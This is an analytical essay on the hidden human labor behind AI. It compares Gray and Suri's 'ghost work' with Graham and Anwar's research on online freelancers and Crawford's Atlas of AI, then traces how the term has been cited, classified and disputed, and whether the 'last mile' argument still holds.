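Most of the disagreement therefore comes from a difference in focus. The 2019 paper examines whether workers have the power to bargain together, and a tip on Facebook adds little to that power. The 2020 paper examines how workers get by, which is closer to what Gray and Suri studied. Anwar and Graham's examples of workers winning better terms mostly involve one person acting alone. Ben, a virtual assistant in Nairobi, twice ended his contract with a Canadian client who refused him a raise. The client hired him back both times, but his pay rose by only half a dollar an hour. Zain, in Ghana, removed finished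 files from a shared folder until his client paid.

It can also be hard to tell cooperation from subcontracting. Jumapili, a former teacher in a small town west of Nairobi, trained a younger man named Seghen and often passes work on to him. Anwar and Graham present this as an example of workers caring for one another. Yet the 2019 paper lists intermediaries as a problem because they conceal the real client. The paper doesn't report how much of the fee Jumapili keeps, so it is unclear how generous her arrangement is. Joseph's arrangement is ambiguous in the same way, since he gave up part of his earnings to borrow an MTurk account.

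### Remedies that cross borders

Graham and colleagues proposed four remedies in 2017: certification schemes, worker organizing, regulation and democratic control of platforms. Gray and Suri's program overlaps with theirs, but Gray and Suri's largest proposals, such as universal healthcare, depend on the government where the worker lives. Universal healthcare in the United States would help Joan in Houston, but not a freelancer in Accra who works for an American client.

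The freelancer's own government may not be much help either. Graham and Anwar's interviewees generally thought that local minimum wages could not be enforced against foreign clients. Graham and Anwar reply that platforms still depend on physical infrastructure and on organizations that governments can regulate. They are right, but they leave the details of cross-border regulation to other work.

Graham also directs Fairwork, a project that puts pressure on platforms without waiting for new laws. Its researchers score platforms out of ten for fairness in pay, conditions, contracts, management and worker representation. Fairwork seems better suited than Turkopticon, which reviews individual requesters, to problems like MTurk's approval ratings, because platforms write the rules and no single requester can fix them. But a low score has no legal force, so it helps only if clients, workers, governments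 or the platforms themselves act on it.

### Crawford at the warehouse

While Graham studies the market for online labor, Kate Crawford studies everything that goes into AI, including the metal in its batteries. In *Atlas of AI*, Crawford (2021) uses "AI" to mean a "massive industrial formation that includes politics, labor, culture, and capital." Her chapter on labor opens in an Amazon warehouse in Robbinsville, New Jersey, where robots carry shelves weighing up to 3,000 pounds to human workers, who pick out the oddly shaped goods that robots can't handle.

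This resembles Gray and Suri's "last mile", but the pickers are Amazon employees who are paid by the hour and work alongside colleagues, so they are not ghost workers in Gray and Suri's sense. Crawford includes them because she wants to know "how humans are increasingly treated like robots", whether or not customers can see the workers.

Her main theme is control over time. Shifts last ten hours, and workers may be off-task for only 15 minutes, not counting an unpaid meal break. Many of the workers she saw wore knee braces, wrist guards or other supports. When she remarked on this, her Amazon guide pointed to vending machines stocked with painkillers. What she saw is disturbing, but she couldn't measure the injury rate from a guided tour.

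Abdi Muse, who runs a community organization in Minneapolis, gave her a more telling account of negotiations between Amazon and its Minnesota workers. Amazon's representatives were willing to discuss many issues but not "the rate", the measure of productivity each worker has to meet. They called it the company's business model. Muse is an organizer, but his account resembles the Turkopticon committee's experience with Amazon.

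Crawford places the warehouse in a long history of managers watching and timing workers. In the 1780s the naval engineer Samuel Bentham designed a circular workshop in Russia so that supervisors at the center could see everyone. His brother Jeremy turned the idea into the panopticon, the prison design that Turkopticon is named after. On plantations in the Americas, overseers watched enslaved people constantly and enforced the pace with violence. Frederick Winslow Taylor later timed the separate movements in a factory job with a stopwatch. More recently, McDonald's has given its workers 22 seconds to assemble a sandwich. Crawford concludes that AI in the workplace continues old methods of exploitation, but with much finer measurement.

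Gray and Suri's history is about farm families, pieceworkers and outsourced staff who did the jobs machines left over, often out of sight. In Crawford's history, workers suffer because managers can watch them closely. Online workers can be both hidden and watched, because a client who has never met a freelancer can still see her screen. Anwar and Graham report that Upwork takes screenshots of workers' computers and that some workers add a second monitor to keep private activity out of the pictures.

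### How Crawford uses *Ghost Work*

Only about six of the chapter's 35 pages deal with crowdwork and other labor that companies pass off as automation. Crawford writes that Gray and Suri call this hidden labor "ghost work" and that Irani calls it "human-fueled automation". In one sentence, she credits these scholars with drawing attention to the people who label data and review content. Crawford has also worked at Microsoft Research, where Gray and Suri were her colleagues.

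Crawford uses Gray and Suri's term "ghost work" but does not discuss their findings about why people do the work or how workers help each other. She describes crowdworkers as "disconnected from other workers doing the same job", which makes them easier to exploit. This is closer to Graham and Anwar's view, and she doesn't explain how it fits with the forums and shared tasks in Gray and Suri's research. She also writes that MTurk workers "bid against one another" for tasks, which is true of Upwork but not of MTurk.

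Crawford relies more heavily on "fauxtomation", the writer Astra Taylor's word for overselling systems as automated when people still do the work. At a self-checkout, the customer does for free what a cashier used to do for pay. Crawford's other examples involve paid workers. The startup x.ai claimed that its AI agent, Amy, could schedule customers' meetings, but contract workers checked and rewrote Amy's messages, sometimes in 14-hour shifts. Amy fits Gray's definition of ghost work well because the company was selling human labor as software.

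The two ideas overlap, but Gray and Suri's paradox concerns new tasks, whereas fauxtomation mainly moves existing tasks to people who are paid less or not at all. Fauxtomation therefore includes the unpaid work customers do at a self-checkout, which Gray and Suri's idea of ghost work leaves out because it covers only paid work.

### AI as an extractive industry

Crawford's labor chapter is part of a larger argument that AI depends on extracting minerals, labor and data. She visits a lithium mine at Silver Peak, Nevada, which supplies material for batteries. Her examples of data extraction include police photographs that a US government agency shares with researchers for testing facial recognition software. The people in the photographs had no say in this, and some have visible injuries. In each case, she argues, companies or institutions take what they need while other people bear much of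 the harm.

Placing crowdwork in this larger system helps explain why it stays hidden. Crawford argues that fair pay for crowdworkers would make AI more expensive and seemingly less efficient, so companies and researchers have a reason not to look closely. They have a similar reason not to look closely at environmental damage, which makes hidden labor seem less peculiar to task platforms. Her approach also includes people whom a study of MTurk or Upwork would miss, such as miners and warehouse staff.

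But calling all this work "extraction" makes it harder to see how the groups of workers differ. A miner may need safer equipment, a warehouse worker a slower pace, and an MTurk worker a way to appeal a rejection. The term also explains little about why people take the work. Kumuda in Chennai earns more from MTurk than anyone else in her town. She may still be underpaid, but we can't understand her choice without looking at her alternatives, as Graham does and as Gray and Suri do.

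The broad category of extraction can also mislead readers. *Mapping the Planetary Costs of AI*, Turning Point's review of the book, describes the crowdsourced labor that trains AI as "often without direct compensation". Crawford distinguishes poorly paid crowdworkers from users who train AI for free, for example by picking out pictures of cars to prove to a website that they are human. The reviewer blurs the two groups, which is easy to do when both appear as victims of the same extraction.

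Crawford hopes that solidarity across occupations will bring change, but most of her examples involve people who can meet in person. About 60 warehouse workers walked out in Eagan, Minnesota. A taxi organizer told her that drivers build solidarity at red lights and in hotel queues. Graham's freelancers have few places to meet, and Crawford doesn't explain how they might join in.

A reviewer on the academic network HASTAC made the more basic criticism that Crawford's labor chapter needed more about the global division of labor and the experiences of workers outside the United States. The reviewer pointed out that data work in Ghana, Kenya and South Africa pays less than software engineering in the US. Crawford does not seem to have replied.

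The criticism is largely fair, though some of the chapter's examples come from outside the United States. They include the electronics manufacturer Foxconn, a Brazilian rubber plantation where rioting workers smashed Henry Ford's time clocks, and a United Nations survey of 3,500 crowdworkers in 75 countries, many of whom earned less than their local minimum wage. Crawford also writes that AI helps companies exploit economic differences between places, which is close to Graham and Anwar's main argument. But she gives the point one sentence, while they explain how the hiring works and what it means for someone like Adele.

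## How Ghost Work has been cited and disputed

Crawford took the term "ghost work" from Gray and Suri but omitted most of their findings. Many later writers have done the same, and some have changed the term's meaning.

### What the book is cited for

Scholars of law and labor were among the first to respond. The labor relations journal ILR Review ran a *Book Review* by Benjamin Shestakofsky (2019) within months of publication. Matt Bodie's Jotwell review is unusual in examining the book's reforms. He admired its account of the workers, including the advantages they saw in working from home or concealing a disability, but he was more critical of its treatment of the law. He objected that Gray and Suri seem to connect a Supreme Court case, NLRB v. Hearst Publications, and the Taft-Hartley Act with the Fair Labor Standards Act, although the first two concern unions, not minimum wages.

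Claartje ter Hoeven of Utrecht University has made more use of the evidence about workers. Her team set out to study in Europe what Gray and Suri had studied in the United States and India. Like them, it posted a survey as a paid task on the platforms. WageIndicator's *Ghostwork*, an interview with her, reports that more than 5,000 people answered. About 73 percent were "explorers", who do the work occasionally or for a short time, and only 8 percent depended on it as their main income. This broadly fits Gray and Suri's finding that most people do a little of the work while a minority does most of it, although ter Hoeven grouped people by motive and Gray and Suri grouped them by activity.

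Ter Hoeven's findings on cooperation differ more from Gray and Suri's. In interviews, most workers said they did not miss having colleagues. When her team brought six of them together for a film, the six began complaining and swapping experiences, and ter Hoeven concluded that they had wanted colleagues after all. Six people are too few to support a firm conclusion, but these workers had apparently never found the forums and friendships that Gray and Suri describe.

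Other researchers each cite the book for a single idea. *The Problems with Proxies* (2024), a study of the requesters who buy data work, cites it for the point that requesters often lose sight of the workers. Casilli (2025), in *Digital Labor and the Inconspicuous Production of Artificial Intelligence*, credits Gray and Suri with the concept of ghost work. He also writes that automation changes who does a job rather than removing it, which is close to their last-mile argument, but there he cites Astra Taylor's "fauxtomation" and similar work.

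### From a condition to an industry

Gray and Suri treat ghost work as a condition that hidden, legally undefined jobs "can easily slip into", and presumably out of, without any change in the task.

Later writers mostly use "ghost work" to mean a kind of labor. In *Data Work and its Layers of (In)visibility*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, Williams and Miceli (2023) apply the term to undervalued work that develops and maintains automated systems. They include people on MTurk and staff at "specialized companies like Sama", an outsourcing firm with offices in East Africa. They also include users who correct AI systems for free, whereas Gray and Suri wrote about paid work. They describe the paid workers as usually vulnerable people in Asia, Latin America and Africa, a description that does not fit well with Joan, a worker in Houston who appears in Gray and Suri's book.

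Casilli takes the term more narrowly to mean the uncredited people who train AI, which would exclude much of the captioning at Amara. During the pandemic, the host of a Council on Foreign Relations roundtable with Gray likewise introduced ghost workers as people who clean up data for training algorithms. In their newspaper commentary *Youth urged to question invisible labor behind AI*, Cao and Lin (2026) use the term for labeling, transcription and filtering violent material, without distinguishing employees from freelancers.

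This broader use has some merit, because employees of an outsourcing firm can be well hidden even though they have a recognized legal status. Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions*, helped moderators in Kenya and Nigeria demand their own files from their employers under the European Union's data protection law, which can apply to workers in Africa if their data passes through Europe. The files included employment contracts and confidentiality agreements that the companies had never given the workers. The contracts did not tell the moderators what their work would consist of, so the companies were hiding the job from the workers as well as from customers.

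The broader use of the term obscures which remedy a worker needs. A new legal definition of employment might help Joan, who has no employer, but it would do little for a moderator who already has one and needs a copy of the contract.

### A typology of AI data work

In *A typology of artificial intelligence data work* (2024), Muldoon, Cant and colleagues, including Mark Graham, tried to sort out this vocabulary. They drew on Graham's earlier research and on 46 interviews with workers and managers at an outsourcing firm in Kenya and Uganda. They argue that each popular term covers the wrong set of jobs. "Microwork" includes consumer surveys that have nothing to do with AI. Some authors use "crowdwork" to mean the same thing as "microwork", while others stretch it to Uber driving. "Ghost work" includes translation, customer service and larger projects. The studies behind these terms also concentrate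 on platforms, so they tend to overlook people who label data in an office.

Their alternative is "AI data work", meaning human work that prepares data for AI systems or evaluates their output. They exclude software engineers, and also content moderators whose decisions do not feed into AI. They then divide the organizations that arrange this work into six types:

| Who arranges the work | Self-employed people on a platform | Employees |
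|---|---|---|
| Outside company with many services | A: MTurk | B: General outsourcing firms |
| Outside company specializing in AI data | C: Appen | D: Sama |
| The AI company itself | E: Microsoft's UHRS | F: In-house staff |

Someone who labels street scenes at home through MTurk belongs to type A, while an employee who labels the same scenes in Sama's Nairobi office belongs to type D. Sama trains its staff, records their skills and can return a faulty batch with new instructions, whereas an MTurk requester usually just rejects faulty work. But employees can still lack job security. Tighanimine and colleagues note that Fairwork found short, rolling contracts to be common at Sama, whose score fell from five out of ten in 2023 to three in the next assessment.

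The typology clears up a confusion in *Ghost Work*. Gray and Suri list CloudFactory as a competitor of CrowdFlower, the platform Ayesha works on, but Muldoon and colleagues classify CloudFactory as a type D outsourcing firm.

But a real job can still fit more than one category. In *Data Labelers Association speaks up for invisible workers*, Arets describes Ephantus Kanyugi, who labeled data at CloudFactory's office in Nairobi before moving to Remotasks, a platform he used from home. On paper he went from type D to type C. Yet CloudFactory had treated him as a freelancer, paying only for the hours he worked, while its regular employees received insurance and pensions. He earned about $180 a month there and spent $80 of it on travel. Remotasks paid him $10 to $20 an hour at first, but later he would work three hours for $2. Muldoon and colleagues present their categories as simplified types,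 so one mixed case does not refute them, but it does show that we can't infer workers' rights from whether they work in an office.

The boundary around content moderation is a bigger problem. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2025) points out that moderators' decisions become data for training automated filters. A moderator may have no way of knowing whether a particular decision will be used this way, and so whether the job counts as AI data work. Ayesha's work is also hard to classify. Muldoon and colleagues mention verifying customers' accounts as ghost work that goes beyond AI data work, but one could equally say that she evaluates the output of Uber's identity check.

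The typology shows who hires a worker and for what, but not whether the customer knows that the worker exists, which was the point of Gray and Suri's term. Ter Hoeven, whose own project is still called GHOSTWORK, told WageIndicator that "ghostwork" is catchy but that researchers now prefer "datawork".

### Do the workers object?

Some workers dislike the way outsiders describe them. *Voices of Workers* (Du and Lease, 2022) analyzed 26 discussions on a Reddit forum for MTurk workers, many of them prompted by journalists looking for interviews. The workers often asked what the interview would pay. One corrected a journalist who had called them "Mturks", insisting that "we're WORKERS (meaning, people)". Another found comparisons with slavery offensive. A third, responding to an article about "virtual sweatshops", said sarcastically that "digital underclass" was the best description of the work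 so far.

Several also had a practical reason to avoid attention, since bad publicity could drive away requesters and good publicity could attract more workers to compete for the same tasks. These forum users may not have been typical, and one said the highest earners rarely bothered with the forum. Still, their comments give some reason to doubt that hidden workers want to become visible.

Pidoux and colleagues make a more political objection. They argue that calling data workers "invisible" or an "underclass" can undermine their struggle to be recognized as skilled workers. Five of the paper's eight authors belong to the African Content Moderators Union, and all five have university degrees. "Underclass" is in the subtitle of *Ghost Work*, but Pidoux and colleagues do not direct the criticism at Gray and Suri, and they cite the book as part of their own study's research tradition. They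 also call the supply chain invisible. Their objection is best understood as a warning against describing people only by what has been done to them.

Joan Kinyua, president of Kenya's Data Labelers Association, told the AI Now Institute, a research organization, "I do not know why we are being invisibilized." She wants to know whom she works for and what she is helping to build.

Others have also used the ghost image. Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan who labels data in Colombia for five platforms, told the news agency AFP, "We're like ghosts. No one knows that we exist" (Rojas, 2025, *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain*). The Communications Workers of America (CWA), a US union, writes of "ghost workers" while giving the name and photograph of one of them, Kirn Gill II, who rates Google search results for a contractor.

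Gray gives the best defence of the term "ghost work". In her interview with Hao, she said that the conditions make this work good or bad, not the tasks. She complained that people sensationalize content moderation as something terrible, when workers see it as a job that takes creativity and judgment. On this view, the term is a criticism of the company that hides the job, not of the person doing it. I find no similar defence of "underclass", which describes the workers themselves and fits badly with ter Hoeven's finding that most platform workers in Europe are only trying out the work.

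### Has the last mile held up?

Progress in AI since 2019 has weakened one reason behind Gray and Suri's last-mile argument. They contrasted the board game go, which has fixed rules and a clear winner, with real tasks such as amending a tax return, which they thought required human judgment. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on such open-ended work by giving them real freelance projects and counting how often the result is judged at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its model Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

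The paradox can still hold, because the index measures whether AI can do existing jobs, not whether its use creates new ones. A client who gets acceptable work from AI about two times in five still needs someone to check every result. That need will probably shrink if the score keeps rising.

New tasks have appeared. Rojas describes Kenyan workers outlining wounds in crime scene photographs so that AI can learn to write autopsy reports. In US lawsuits, workers say they had to talk to a chatbot about subjects such as how to poison someone. Nobody needed that task before chatbots could give dangerous answers. 404 Media reports on a Kenyan organizer who had done the human labor behind AI sex bots. Casilli expects AI to keep depending on human workers, since models learn from past data and need people to keep them up to date, and he suspects that complete automation may be unattainable.

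Gray and Suri also made a riskier prediction, that as companies sell more AI assistants, "we'll need more and more people to step in". The evidence for this is much weaker. The consultancy Grand View Research valued the data collection and labeling market at $2.22 billion in 2022, according to Muldoon and colleagues, and data labeling at $3.8 billion in 2024, according to Rojas. But these figures measure spending, which could easily rise while the number of workers falls. Outlier, a subsidiary of the data company Scale AI, advertises $30 to $50 an hour for specialists in subjects such as biology or coding. Fuentes earns 5 to 25 cents a task, so one hour of a $40 specialist costs as much as 160 to 800 of her tasks. Sama also says that its software makes annotation two to four times as efficient.

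The new tasks may also not go to the people who lost the old ones. Remotasks, another Scale AI subsidiary, suddenly cut off Kenyan labelers in March 2024, and they say it still owed them money. Scale AI told AFP that it had closed accounts for breaking the rules and had paid for all completed work. Labelers who lose their accounts can't quickly gain the expertise of a biologist. Justin, who had to look up what a camelback couch was, would not qualify for most of Outlier's specialist work.

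Rojas's report came out in October 2025, the same month as the 2.5 percent score, so it can't show how demand changed as AI agents improved. Before an AI summit in India in 2026, Kinyua still thought AI was the biggest employer of young Kenyans, but this was her impression and not a count.

Suri now studies how AI affects work more generally. In *Working with AI* (2025), he and four Microsoft colleagues analyzed 200,000 conversations with the company's Copilot chatbot to estimate which occupations AI could assist most.
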